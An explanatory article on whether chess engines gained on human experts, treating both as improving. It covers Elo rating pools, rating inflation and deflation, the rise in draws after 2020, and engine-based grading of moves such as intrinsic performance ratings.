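# Comparing how fast machines and human experts improve when both are moving targets

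## What does it mean to say that a machine is gaining on human experts?

A machine is gaining on human experts when it improves faster than they do. Experts improve because they inherit better theory, train longer, and in some fields study with the machines. If a program and the experts both improve by 30 points in a year, the program has not gained on them. Most discussions of machine progress overlook this because they compare the machine's results only with its own results from the previous year and treat the experts' performance as fixed.

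Chess is the best-documented case of machines overtaking human experts. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978, and he won the bet. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Today's chess programs have ratings above 3600, while the highest rating any human has reached is 2882. It is much less clear how fast the machines were gaining before they overtook humans, or whether in some years they were gaining at all.

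Write H(t) for the strength of the top human experts at time t, and M(t) for the strength of the best machine, both in the same units. The *gap* is

G(t) = M(t) − H(t),

which is negative as long as the humans lead. The *closing rate* is the machine's rate of improvement minus the humans' rate, in points a year, and so it is also the rate at which G changes. A machine that adds 40 points a year while the experts add 15 has a closing rate of 25. If the experts add 40 as well, the closing rate is zero, however good the new version looks beside the old one. It can also be negative, when a machine improves and still falls further behind.

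How far a machine is behind human experts is a separate question from how fast that gap is closing, though people often confuse the two. A machine can be far behind and gaining, or level with the experts and not gaining. In *Man vs Machine*, the chess statistician Sonas (2003) asked how large the gap was and then who was improving faster, which he treated as a much harder question.

### From scores to points

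The units come from Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master who in the 1950s worked out how to give every player a number based on the results of games. That number is the player's Elo rating. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, reduces the system to one axiom: a given difference in rating corresponds to a given expected share of the points in a series of games. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

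E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Players with equal ratings (D = 0) each expect to score half the points. At D = 200, the power of ten is 0.316, so the stronger player's expected score E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. At D = 400, the stronger player expects to score ten points for every one the opponent scores, or about 91 per cent of the points. The 400 in the formula is a convention that gives a player with a 200-point advantage an expected score of about three quarters. After each event, a player's rating rises if they scored more than the formula predicted and falls if they scored less.

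The formula also runs backwards, from a score to a difference:

D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)).

If a 100-game match ends 85–15, the ratio of the scores is 5.67, its logarithm is 0.753, and D is 301 points. Sonas used these numbers for the early 1990s, when, by his estimate, top grandmasters were roughly 300 points above the best computers, so G was about −300.

Counting in points rather than percentages keeps steady progress from looking like acceleration. Suppose a machine starts 300 points behind the experts and closes the gap by 50 points a year. Its expected score against them rises by about four percentage points in the first year and about seven in the sixth, when it draws level.

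### What a rating leaves open

Elo's formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding any constant c to every rating leaves each difference unchanged, because (R₁ + c) − (R₂ + c) = R₁ − R₂, so no prediction changes. Statisticians know the formula as a case of the Bradley–Terry model for paired comparisons. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, that results can determine the strengths in such a model only up to an added constant. Somebody therefore has to choose the constant. The United States Chess Federation picked 1500 for its average club player, a choice that Levanzov (2026) rightly calls arbitrary in *The origin and accuracy of ELO rating*.

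One free constant is harmless when all players are in the same rating pool, meaning that games link them, either directly or through a chain of opponents. But if humans play only humans and engines play only engines, there are two pools. Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021), in *$\ell_{\infty}$-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*, cite the classical result that game outcomes determine the strengths, up to that one constant, if and only if the network of comparisons is connected. If the network is in separate pieces, each piece needs its own constant, a rule that *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) states in general form. With two free constants, the difference in strength between the best human and the best engine can be any number.

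This matters because most of the evidence on chess comes from two lists. FIDE, the World Chess Federation, has published Elo ratings of human players since 1971 and now does so monthly. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, known as SSDF, started a list of engines in 1984, based mostly on games that its members arranged between programs on specified hardware. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) draws on 162,991 games by 435 computers. A rating of 2800 on one list does not necessarily mean the same strength as 2800 on the other. SSDF's *Who is responsible for "The Swedish Rating List"?* warns that computers tested only against computers get ratings valid only among themselves, and explains that the association used several hundred games against people to set the level of the list. SSDF also changed that level more than once. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, in 2000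 it took 100 points off the computers' ratings because the top of the list had come out too high against humans. This lowered every engine by 100 points relative to human players without changing the expected score between any two engines.

### Which games fix which quantity

Games between humans and machines, or *bridging games*, connect the two pools. A match in a given year determines the gap for that year by the backwards formula above, and matches in different years determine the closing rate, but they do not determine either side's own rate of improvement. Suppose the gap shrinks from −300 to −200 over ten years, a closing rate of 10 points a year. The match results would be the same whether the machines gained 100 points while the humans stood still, or the machines gained 600 and the humans 500.

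The reason is again the free constant, which can differ from one date to another. If every player in a pool becomes 20 points stronger over a winter, their expected scores against each other are the same in spring as in autumn. People who played in both seasons can link the two only if their strength did not change, and whether it changed is the question. Measuring the change requires a *fixed yardstick*, a measure that stays the same while the players improve. One example is using the same engine to evaluate every move in both old and new games.

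Progress is easier to measure in chess engines than in human players. An old program on its old hardware plays as well today as it did originally, so testers can measure machine progress by running it against its successors. The same test is impossible for humans, because the grandmasters of 1993 can't play today's grandmasters in their 1993 form.

| Evidence | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
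|---|---|---|
| Games among humans in one period | Differences among those humans | The humans' own rate; the gap |
| Games among engines | Differences among engines, including old and new versions | The gap; the humans' rate |
| Bridging games at one date | The gap at that date | The closing rate; both sides' own rates |
| Bridging games at several dates | The closing rate | How much of it is machine progress and how much human |
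| A fixed yardstick applied to both sides over time | Each side's own rate, and so the closing rate | How its units convert into rating points |

The entries for bridging games are less reliable than they look in the table, because there are so few of these games. Regan puts the number of notable human–computer games played under standard tournament conditions over forty years in the low hundreds, with at most a dozen for any major version of one machine. With a dozen games between equal sides, the standard error of the rating gap is about 100 points if none is drawn and about 70 if half are. Li and colleagues find more generally that estimates of strength get worse when only a few comparisons connect two dense groups.

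Lopsided results also make the gap hard to estimate. In 1989 the machine Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0, and putting E = 1 into the inverted formula makes D infinite. Such a match gives a lower bound on the gap (a weak one, after four games) but no upper bound. A finite estimate requires each side to get at least a draw.

The comparison also assumes that a point means the same thing in both pools. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, by Berg, checked the Elo formula against about 2.1 million games among human players rated at least 2000 and nearly 100,000 games among engines rated above 2900. Players much weaker than their opponents did somewhat better than the formula predicts among humans, and somewhat worse among engines. These errors are modest, but because they run in opposite directions, 200 points of progress against other engines may not be worth exactly 200 points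 against people. In some cases, no set of single-number strengths can reproduce the results, as Fang and colleagues illustrate with rock–paper–scissors. If engine X regularly beats engine Y, but Y does better than X against grandmasters, then M depends on whether it is measured against engines or grandmasters.

### Which human experts

H needs a definition as well, and "the top human experts" has at least three in common use.

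It may mean that the machine is gaining on a named person. Levy's bet was about a named person, and so is any chart that compares the best engine with Kasparov. Named people have good and bad years, age, and retire. Regan used the quality of Levy's moves in two matches against machines to estimate his strength at 2280 in 1978 and 1820 in 1989. The margins of error are over 400 and over 500 points, so Levy may not have declined. If he did, his decline accounts for part of the machines' gain on him.

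"Human experts" may mean whoever is in the top ten at the time, which is probably what most people have in mind when they ask whether machines have caught up with "the best humans". H can then rise without anybody improving, because a stronger newcomer pushes out the tenth player.

Or it may mean a fixed level of skill, such as that of a typical new grandmaster in some chosen year. H is then constant by definition, the closing rate equals the machine's own rate, and any machine that improves is gaining. A rating can stand in for such a level only if reaching it takes the same skill every year. Sonas, who charted the engines against Kasparov, also collected computers' results against opponents rated 2700 or more. But 2700 would not mark a fixed level if there were rating inflation, a rise in ratings without a matching rise in skill, or deflation, the reverse. In the University at Buffalo course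 notes *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), Regan counts 31 players above 2700, against more than 50 before the pandemic, and adds "Deflation?" in brackets.

The comparison also depends on when the experts were measured and what help they had. A *frozen baseline* is human performance recorded once and reused for later machines. A *current baseline* is the performance of human experts at the time of the machine's test. An *assisted baseline* is the performance of human experts who may use AI tools. In chess, a match is enough to compare a machine with a current baseline, but a frozen baseline needs a fixed yardstick because those experts can no longer play as they did then. With an assisted baseline, H depends partly on M. An expert who copied every answer from the newest machine would perform as well as it, so the machine could pull ahead only if experts misused good advice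 or had to work with an older version.

An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose the machine's strength rises from 2600 to 2750 in five years, measured on a fixed scale. Over the same years, unaided experts improve from 2800 to 2900. Experts with tools go from 2900 to 3100, because their tools improve too.

| Baseline | Humans, year 0 | Humans, year 5 | Gap, year 0 | Gap, year 5 | Closing rate (points a year) |
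|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at year 0 | 2800 | 2800 | −200 | −50 | +30 |
| Current | 2800 | 2900 | −200 | −150 | +10 |
| Assisted | 2900 | 3100 | −300 | −350 | −10 |

The machine's expected score against the frozen baseline rises from 24 to 43 per cent, and at that pace it draws level in less than two more years. Against the current baseline, its score rises only from 24 to 30 per cent, and drawing level would take another fifteen years. Against experts with tools, its score falls from 15 to 12 per cent, and if the rates hold, it never catches up.

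## Why can chess ratings miss human improvement?

A player's rating moves only when results differ from what the ratings predict. After each game the new rating is

R′ = R + K(S − E),

where S is the score (1, ½ or 0), E is the expected score from Elo's formula, and K sets how many points a single game can move. FIDE uses K = 10 for players who have reached 2400.

If two players are rated 2600 and 2500, the formula gives the stronger one an expected score of 0.64 a game, or 6.4 points in ten games. If both become 100 points stronger over the next year, the difference between them is still 100. The 2600 player still scores about 6.4 out of ten, so the actual score minus the expected score (S − E) averages zero and neither rating moves. The ratings miss the improvement because neither player can play their own self of a year earlier, against whom each would now score 64 per cent.

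If only the 2500 player had improved, the two would now be equally strong. Ten games between them would end about 5–5, so the improved player would gain 10 × (5 − 3.6) = 14 rating points and the other would lose 14 despite playing as well as before.

When both players have the same K, one gains exactly what the other loses, so the average rating in a pool that nobody joins or leaves stays the same even if the standard of play changes. A player's rating rises only if they improve faster than the pool does, and a player who improves more slowly than average loses points while getting better. Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, a report on FIDE's rating system, pointed out that juniors constantly improve, play each other and merely swap points. Chess Scotland's rating system avoids this by adding points to a junior's rating before working out the opponent's expected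 score, so two equally rated juniors who draw both gain.

When all human players improve together, subtracting their ratings from engine ratings distorts the estimate of the closing rate. If an engine gains 40 points in a year and every human in the FIDE pool improves by the equivalent of 15, the FIDE ratings don't change, so the estimate is 40 points a year instead of 25.

### Newcomers and leavers

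Real rating pools gain and lose players, which can shift the whole scale. Suppose thirty players of equal strength all have a rating of 1800. Ten equally strong newcomers join, but the federation starts them at 1500. The newcomers score more than their ratings predict and take points from the other thirty until all forty are level, at (30 × 1800 + 10 × 1500) / 40 = 1725. The original thirty have each lost 75 points without playing any worse, which is called deflation. Newcomers who start too high cause inflation in the same way. Departures can also cause deflation. A junior who enters at 1500, improves to 1900 and then gives up chess takes 400 points won from opponents out of the pool.

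Over any period, then, a player's rating changes by roughly

own improvement − average improvement of the pool + shift of the scale,

and the rating list contains only the total.

FIDE's scale has probably shifted in both directions. For many years a man needed a rating of about 2200 to appear on the list. Sonas (2009), in *Rating inflation*, explained how such a floor could push ratings up. Among players whose real level is 2000, only those who have a lucky run get onto the list, at 2200 or more. The newcomers are therefore overrated as a group, and they later lose the surplus to everyone else. In line with this, Sonas found that players tended to lose points during their first thirty rated games. But the floor was just as high from 1976 to 1984, when he found no inflation, and he admitted that he did not understand why the rate of inflation had changed so much. In *Report about K factor*,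 written the same year, he told FIDE that it was hard to blame any single factor.

The floor later came down in steps to 1000, and the pressure on ratings reversed. From 2010 to 2013, newcomers who started low gained points in their first fifteen games and those who started high lost them, which roughly balanced out. By 2015–2019 many more newcomers were starting low. Sonas called the result a "deflation engine". It would reach the elite last, because they mostly play one another, but Sonas (2023) argued in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, an earlier report to FIDE, that it had already reached them. Between November 2020 and October 2023 the number of players rated 2600 or more fell from 269 to 234, even though the whole pool was growing. The grandmaster Michal Krasenkow objected to the proposed remedy, and Sonas conceded that FIDE was still awarding grandmaster titles at its old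 rate, about 54 a year. This also worried him, because the number of players rated 2000–2399 had grown by half between 2004 and 2019 without producing more grandmasters.

That inference is reasonable, though it assumes that a larger base of strong players should produce more grandmasters. FIDE accepted most of it, and in March 2024 it raised every rating below 2000 by up to 400 points and changed the formula for first ratings.

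### More players above 2700, or weaker players at 2700?

People use the word "inflation" for two different things. One is that a rating no longer marks the elite because many more players are now above it. The other is that players with a given rating are weaker than players with the same rating used to be. Only the second is rating inflation in the strict sense.

Sonas counted one player rated at least 2700 in 1979 (the world champion, Anatoly Karpov), six in 1994 and 33 in 2009. The psychologist Howard (2026), in *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, counted 35 in July 2026. These counts can't show whether a 2700 player today is as good as Karpov was in 1979. Howard believes that 2700 still represents the same skill as in 1971, but he bases this on studies of the moves' quality, some of them using machine learning, rather than on the rating lists.

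Sonas reached a different view in 2009 by tracking the rating of whoever held a given world rank. The tenth-ranked player had 2620 points in January 1976 and 2615 in January 1984. That rating then rose from 2605 in 1987 to 2640 in 1991 and 2675 in 1995. He argued that advances in chess knowledge could not explain the rise, because knowledge had presumably also advanced in the flat years. He was right that an improvement shared by all players cannot raise ratings, but for the same reason, the flat years are no evidence that players did not improve. Better play could have raised the top ratings only if the top players had improved more than the rest, and Sonas found that the gaps between the 100th, 500th and 1,000th players had hardly changed.

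Howard also reports that the mean rating of players rated at least 2205 has been roughly constant since the early 1980s. This is weak evidence of a stable scale, because an average above a cut-off changes very little when all ratings shift. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve with a mean of 1950 and a standard deviation of 270. The players above 2205 then average about 2350. If everyone gained 100 points, the share of players above 2205 would rise from 17 to 28 per cent, but their average would rise by just 23 points because most of the added players would be only slightly above the cut-off. FIDE's rating history suggests the same insensitivity. Sonas measured a rise of about 130 points at the 500th and 1,000th places between 1985 and 2009, while Howard's average stayed roughly flat. The mean of *all* players is an even worse measure, since it fell steeply each time FIDE lowered the minimum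 rating.

Howard also cites Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882, which nobody has beaten since May 2014, and suggests that the best humans may be near their limit. That may be right, but the record would also stand if the leading players and the rest of the pool had improved together, or if deflation had pulled the top ratings down. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Carlsen at 2804 in December 2026, his lowest rating since November 2010 and 12 points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura. His rating may have fallen since its peak because he got worse or because his opponents got better.

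### A larger population has better players at the top

The best players can also become stronger because more people play, even if nobody is better trained. Suppose strength in a population follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points. Among 1,000 players, the tenth best is on the edge of the top 1 per cent, about 465 points above the average. Among 10,000 players, the tenth best is on the edge of the top 0.1 per cent, about 618 points above the average. Tenfold growth in the population therefore makes the tenth-best player about 150 points stronger, while the average player is no better. If "human experts" means the current top ten, this is real progress that a machine has to match.

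Howard's comparison assumes that newcomers are as likely as the existing players to be very good. FIDE's first list had 555 players, and the July 2026 list had about 560,000, but the comparison overstates the growth in talent because the minimum rating for inclusion fell in between. A club player who is listed only because of the lower minimum was never a candidate for the top ten.

Sonas rejected population growth as an explanation for the rise in top ratings because he found that the rating gaps between ranks stayed constant. He reasoned that if FIDE had simply been sampling more players of every strength, the gap between the 100th and the 1,000th player should have shrunk. With the bell curve above, it does shrink, from 209 points to 153, when the population grows from 10,000 players to 100,000. But with a curve where the number of players drops by the same proportion with every additional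 100 points, the gap stays constant however large the population becomes. The constant gaps therefore weaken the population explanation without ruling it out.

### The rise in draws after 2020

Ratings ignore one piece of information in the results. A player who wins one game and loses one has the same score as a player who draws both. Stronger players draw more often, so if draws become more common between players whose ratings have not changed, both players may have improved. (In Go almost no game ends in a draw, so there is no such clue.)

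*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) looks for this effect around September 2020, when Stockfish 12 came out. It was the first version of this free engine to evaluate positions with a neural network. The paper uses 3.9 million classical tournament games played from March 2015 to November 2023 between players rated at least 1500. Its main comparison is between 2.9 million games from before March 2020 and 800,000 from September 2021 onwards, leaving out the Covid period in between.

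The share of draws rose from 23.6 to 27.7 per cent. To check whether a change in who was playing explained this, Ben-Moshe and Genesove estimated the probability of a draw for every combination of average rating and rating difference, before and after Covid. Two players rated 2000, for example, drew about 30 per cent of their games before Covid and 35 per cent after. Changes in the mix of ratings accounted for only 0.2 points of the rise. Among pairs of players who met in both periods with the same colours, the share of draws at given ratings still rose by four points. Before Covid, the share of draws at given ratings had been rising by only about 0.2 points a year.

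They then fitted a straight line, f(R) = 559.9 + 0.792R, that converts a later rating R into the rating a player would have needed before Covid to get the same results. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the points that FIDE added in March 2024 to correct for deflation.

| Rating after Covid | Equivalent before Covid | Difference | FIDE's correction in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 1906 | +206 | +120 |
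| 1800 | 1986 | +186 | +80 |
| 1900 | 2065 | +165 | +40 |
| 2000 | 2144 | +144 | 0 |
| 2300 | 2382 | +82 | 0 |

Replacing the later ratings with these equivalents removes 94 per cent of the squared difference between the two periods' draw probabilities. It does about as well for White wins and Black wins, which Ben-Moshe and Genesove did not use to fit the line. But the wins are only partly an independent test, because the three probabilities must sum to one. Once the draws fit, the total of the wins fits too, and only the split between White and Black is new information.

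Ben-Moshe and Genesove found that players' ranks changed in much the same way over three years spanning Covid as over three years entirely before it. For players starting in any given fifth of the ranking, the predicted later rank differed by at most 0.2 percentile points between the two periods. If only some players had benefited from the new engines, they should have overtaken the others, or players who started at similar ranks should have ended up further apart. Neither happened to any notable degree.

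The ratings hardly changed because most of the extra draws replaced wins and losses in similar numbers. Between players 200 rating points apart with an average rating of 2000, the favourite won 5.2 percentage points less often, drew 4.7 more often and lost 0.5 more often. The favourite therefore scored 0.029 of a point less per game, which is equivalent to changing the rating difference by less than 30 points. The mapping implies that the level of both players shifted by several times as much.

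### Do more draws mean better play?

Ben-Moshe and Genesove treat the engine as a possible explanation, but they can't separate its effect from the pandemic's. Stockfish 12 came out during the interruption and everyone could download it, so there is no group of players without access to compare with. Their data contain no moves, openings or records of engine use. They can rule out temporary rustiness or caution after the break, because the extra draws had not faded by late 2023, and they found no rule change that would explain the timing. But players may have returned from eighteen months of mostly online chess with different openings or less appetite for risk, which would produce the same timing.

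Rating deflation could also produce apparent gains. If a 2060-rated player whose strength never changed lost 60 points to improving juniors, that player would be rated 2000 but still draw like a 2060, and the mapping would count the difference as a gain. FIDE's corrections in the table and the mapping's gains are both largest at the lowest ratings, although FIDE was correcting more than a decade of deflation. But deflation can't explain all the gains, because it doesn't change how two particular people play each other. Among pairs who met in both periods with the same colours, the share of draws rose from 29.7 to 34.4 per cent before any adjustment for ratings, while the average rating in those games hardly changed.

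Even a real change in how people play need not be an improvement. Suppose each player independently makes a losing mistake with probability p, and the game is drawn if neither or both do. The draw rate is then 1 − 2p(1 − p). If p falls from 0.3 to 0.1, draws rise from 58 to 82 per cent, but if p falls from 0.7 to 0.5, draws fall from 58 to 50 per cent, although both players have improved. Among real tournament players, better play seems to bring more draws. Before Covid, two players rated 1700 drew 27 per cent of their games, and two rated 2300 drew 40 per cent. But these figures compare different players in the same period. Reading the later increase in draws as progress means assuming that players who start drawing like stronger players have become stronger, when they could also draw more by choosing safer openings or agreeing to draws sooner.

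The size of the mapping is another reason to interpret it carefully. Taken literally, it means that someone rated 1700 in 2022 would be expected to score 77 per cent against someone rated 1700 in 2018. That would be a huge gain for ordinary club players to get from a better engine, when the engines they already had were far stronger than any human. Some shared improvement is likely, given the rise within repeated pairings, but the 144 or 206 points probably reflect how much more often people draw rather than how much better they play. Separating skill from cautious play would require the moves of the games, which Ben-Moshe and Genesove did not have.

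## How can human progress be measured on a fixed scale?

The result of a game from 1979 shows only who did better that day, but an engine can still grade the recorded moves. If the same engine grades this year's games with the same settings, both sets of games are measured on the same scale. If today's players lose less value per move than their predecessors did, they have probably improved, regardless of how their ratings have changed.

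### From a game to an average error

Grading takes four steps:

1. Choose the games by a rule, such as every game in a tournament or every game between players with certain ratings. Picking famous games would favour brilliant play.
2. Leave out moves that reveal little about skill. Researchers usually skip the first eight or ten moves, which players often know by heart, and positions where one side is already winning easily.
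3. Let the engine evaluate each remaining position to a fixed depth. It expresses values in pawns, so +1.00 is an advantage worth one pawn. The error is the value of the engine's preferred move minus the value of the move played. If these are +0.30 and +0.10, the player has lost 0.20.
4. Add up the errors and divide by the number of moves. A player who loses 2.4 pawns over 30 graded moves has an *average error* of 0.08.

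In *Computer analysis of world chess champions* (2006), the computer scientists Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko compared the champions' moves with those preferred by the program Crafty, which searched to a depth of 12 plies (a ply is one move by one side). After they adjusted for the complexity of the positions, José Raúl Capablanca, champion from 1921 to 1927, had the lowest average error. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), Regan and Haworth pointed out that Crafty was no longer an elite program, that 12 plies was shallow, and that a study of champions covers very few players. Their main concern was that Guid and Bratko had evaluated only two moves in each position, the one played and the one Crafty preferred. A player who finds the only good move deserves more credit than one who picks any of five nearly equal moves, but an average error treats them alike.

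### A rating computed from moves

Regan and Haworth therefore had the engine Rybka 3 evaluate up to 50 moves in every position, and described a player by the probability of choosing each one. Their model needs a measure of how bad a move is, and the raw loss in pawns turned out to be a poor one. In *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, Regan, Macieja and Haworth (2011) found that masters who are about half a pawn ahead lose almost twice as much per move as masters in level positions. This is probably because people judge a loss in proportion to the advantage they already have, not because masters play half as well when slightly ahead.

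The model therefore gives a small change in value at an advantage of z pawns a weight of only 1/(1 + |z|). Losing half a pawn from a level position counts as ln 1.5 = 0.41, while losing half a pawn when two pawns ahead counts as ln(3/2.5) = 0.18. Call this scaled loss δ. If the best move has probability p₀, a move that is worse by δ has probability

p = p₀^x, where x = exp((δ/s)^c).

An equally good move has δ = 0, so x = 1 and the two moves are equally likely. As δ grows, x grows and the move becomes less likely. The probabilities of all the legal moves must add up to one, which determines p₀. (Regan and Haworth derived this form. Two later papers print the exponent with a minus sign, which would make bad moves likelier than good ones.)

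The model describes a player's skill with two parameters, s and c. The *sensitivity* s is lower for players who are better at telling slightly inferior moves from the best one. The *consistency* c measures how reliably a player avoids large mistakes, and higher values are better. For example, a level position might offer just two moves, one of which loses half a pawn. The model gives the better move a probability of 83 per cent with the values fitted to players rated 2700 (s = 0.080, c = 0.513), and 74 per cent with the values for players rated 1600 (s = 0.168, c = 0.436).

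To turn s and c into one number, Regan and colleagues calculated how much a player with those values would be expected to lose per move on a fixed set of positions. Everyone's expected error then refers to the same positions, even though the players' own games differed in difficulty. For players rated 2700 the expected average error was 0.0572, and for players rated 2200 it was 0.0883. A straight line through six such levels gives the *intrinsic performance rating*, or IPR:

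IPR = 3571 − 15413 × expected average error.

At 0.0572 pawns per move, the second term is 882, so the IPR is about 2689. A change of one thousandth of a pawn per move shifts the IPR by 15 points, so even small distortions in the grading matter.

The method's main advantage is the amount of data. A professional may play only 50 games in a year, but those games contain about 1,500 decisions, as Regan (2012) pointed out in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*. The IPR also falls when players have less time, as any measure of quality should. In *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, Regan (2025) put play with 15 minutes a side plus ten seconds a move 240 points below normal tournament play, and play with three minutes a side plus two seconds a move 575 points below it.

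An Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR) is still a rough measure for one player in one event. At the 2011 Canadian Open, Regan and colleagues found individual IPRs that differed by up to about 450 points from ratings based on the same players' results. Averaged over 32 players, the two ratings differed by only 31 points.

### Did a rating of 2500 keep its meaning?

Regan and Haworth collected games in which both players had ratings close to 2600, 2500 and so on, from three periods: 1976–79, 1991–94 and 2006–09. Regan and colleagues fitted the IPR formula only to the 2006–09 games, then applied it to the two earlier periods.

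| Players' rating | IPR, 1976–79 | IPR, 1991–94 | IPR, 2006–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | – | 2659 | 2698 |
| 2600 | 2609 | 2609 | 2589 |
| 2500 | 2547 | 2537 | 2528 |
| 2400 | 2406 | 2406 | 2435 |
| 2300 | 2257 | 2248 | 2304 |
| 2200 | – | 2173 | 2192 |

If ratings had inflated in the strict sense, earlier players at each level would have higher IPRs than later ones. Their IPRs are about 20 points higher at 2600 and 2500, but lower at 2400 and 2300. Averaged over the four levels with data from both ends of the thirty-year period, the IPR at a given rating rose by 9 points. If s and c are allowed to vary freely in the fit, it fell by 11 points. Both figures have a margin of error of about 35 points, so the data are consistent with a stable scale and rule out inflation or deflation of more than one or two points a year.

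The average error across whole tournaments supports the same conclusion. Regan and colleagues grouped tournaments by their players' average rating and found that the error at a given rating had not risen over time. In tournaments with an average rating above 2650, it had fallen somewhat since 1990, which suggests slight rating deflation.

Their argument from the number of players is weaker. They fitted the number of players rated above about 2200 with a logistic curve, which grows in proportion to the population at first and then levels off, here at about 22,250 players. Because the curve fits closely, they concluded that population growth explains the increase without any inflation. But a curve with three adjustable numbers will fit almost any smooth S-shaped growth. Steady inflation would also have pushed more players above 2200 every year, so the fit can't be used to distinguish inflation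 from population growth.

The evidence from players' moves is good enough to change how we interpret the rise in top ratings. Sonas attributed that rise to inflation, but if a given rating still meant the same skill, most of it was real progress. No rule of the rating system ensures this stability, which requires the shift of the scale to offset the average improvement of the player pool. It seems to have roughly done so until 2009, but may not have in the years when Sonas found deflation.

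### How much have the best players improved?

Since an IPR needs only the moves, it extends to players who died before Elo devised his system. Regan and colleagues gave Adolf Anderssen, who won the London tournament of 1851, an IPR of 2004 for that event. Wilhelm Steinitz reached 2486 at London in 1883, the final of St Petersburg 1914 came to 2575, and five elite events in 2010 averaged 2769. They called this a "steady progression". The overall rise is hard to doubt, but the list does not support the word "steady", and the rate depends heavily on which events one picks. Straight lines through different parts of it give these slopes:

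| Events from the list | Number of events | Slope (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| All, 1896–2010 | 21 | +2.5 |
| St Petersburg 1914 (final) to Linares 1994 | 7 | −1.0 |
| Linares 1993 to the events of 2010 | 13 | +14 |

The list has no tournament between 1962 and 1993, and then two from Linares in Spain, where the IPRs were more than 150 points below the players' average ratings. The estimated gain therefore depends on the starting tournament. The best players gained 16 points a year from Linares 1994 (2517) to the average of 2010, but only 6 a year if the starting point is Dortmund 1995, which Regan's compendium puts at 2680. The IPR for a single tournament can also change between publications. The Hague 1948 had an IPR of 2639 in the 2011 paper and 2510 in the compendium a year later.

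Pooling many events narrows the margin of error. For tournaments with an average rating of at least 2750, mostly from 2007 to 2012, Regan graded 51,962 moves and got an IPR of 2742, with a margin of about 20. For Montreal 1979, which included many of the leading players of its day, he got 2588, with a margin of 75. The gain is 154 points in about 29 years, or roughly 5 a year, give or take nearly 3. The players' average ratings rose by 138 points between the same events, so the two measures agree well. The estimate still relies on a single tournament for its starting point.

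Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) provide a much longer series in *Life cycle patterns of cognitive performance over the long run*. They used an engine to grade more than 1.6 million moves from over 24,000 chess games played between 1890 and 2014 by world champions and their opponents. ScienceAlert puts the number of players at more than 4,000, and Nautilus reports that the engine was Stockfish 8, rated above 3200. Many players appear at several ages, so the data can be used to track individuals through their careers as well as to compare generations. Players' performance rose steeply until their early twenties, peaked at around 35 and declined after 45. The general level also rose throughout the twentieth century, and faster in the 1990s.

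The age at which players reached a given level also fell. Strittmatter and colleagues linked this to cohort effects, which are differences between people born at different times, rather than period effects, which would affect everyone playing in a given year. If so, the top ten can improve quickly as younger players join it, even if an individual champion improves little. However, the long-run trend is hard to interpret because the kind of person who gets to play a world champion may have changed since 1890. Following individuals through their careers accounts for ageing but not for this possible change in the sample.

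*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) avoids this problem by studying the 20 highest-rated players of every year from 1985 to 2021, along with the top 20 under 20 and the top 20 over 65. Stockfish 16 graded 11.6 million decisions, half of them made by the players' opponents. The main measure was accuracy, a percentage that takes into account whether a mistake matters to the outcome. Bilalić and colleagues describe the improvement as mostly steady over four decades. But their smoothed curve for the top 20 is flat until the mid or late 1990s, rises until the early 2010s, levels off, and dips at the end of that decade. The juniors improved sharply in the late 1990s.

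The plateau somewhat supports Howard's suggestion that the best humans are near their limit, but the last few years of the data look odd. The over-65s made significantly better decisions than the best juniors, who normally have much higher ratings. Few seniors played in some years, and the juniors may have played more complicated games. Accuracy also doesn't convert directly into rating points, so nobody can subtract this trend from an engine's annual gain to calculate how fast the gap between humans and engines closes.

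Another approach follows how the engine's evaluation changes during a game rather than individual errors. *Move-by-move dynamics of the advantage in chess matches reveals population-level learning* (2012) found that White's typical advantage had grown over 150 years. This suggests that players have learned to make better use of the first move, though we can't tell from it how many points stronger they have become.

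### Is the engine a fair judge?

Engines used in such studies are often weaker than they should be, because grading is slow. Acher and Esnault (2016) graded 270 million positions with Stockfish in *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines*. Each position took about six seconds, so one machine would have needed some 50 years. Regan and Haworth's method is slower still, since it evaluates every reasonable move. They stopped Rybka at a reported depth of 13, where its playing strength was only about 2650 to 2700, so some of the players it graded were stronger than it was. If such a player finds a strong move that the engine underrates, the engine counts it as an error.

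The obvious remedy is to use a stronger engine, but doing so has changed at least one important result very little. Regan rated Montreal 1979 at 2575 using Stockfish 11 and a newly fitted model, compared with 2588 using Rybka. A shallow engine probably does better than its rating suggests because it still catches the clear tactical mistakes that hurt players most.

Engines also tend to rank some kinds of moves above others that are about as good. A generation of players that trains with engines may pick up the same preferences, and so match the engine's moves more often without winning more. This is a serious problem for studies that count how often players find the engine's first choice. It matters less for studies that measure average error, because choosing between two nearly equal moves has almost no effect on the score.

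Differences in difficulty between positions are a harder problem. *Game Intelligence* (2023) makes the standard complaint that losing a given fraction of a pawn in a winning position is very different from losing it in a level one. Scaling by advantage addresses much of this, as does grading everyone on the same reference positions, but some positions with the same evaluation are harder to play. In Regan's 2025 data, players rated 2000 to 2200 had an IPR of 3235 on moves they made within ten seconds and 1235 on moves that took them ten to fifteen minutes. They moved quickly when the choice was easy, and the model did not fully allow for that. Over all their moves, the IPR was about right, so the method works as long as the mix of easy and hard positions stays similar. If that mix changes from one decade to the next, the IPR will change even if the players' skill does not.

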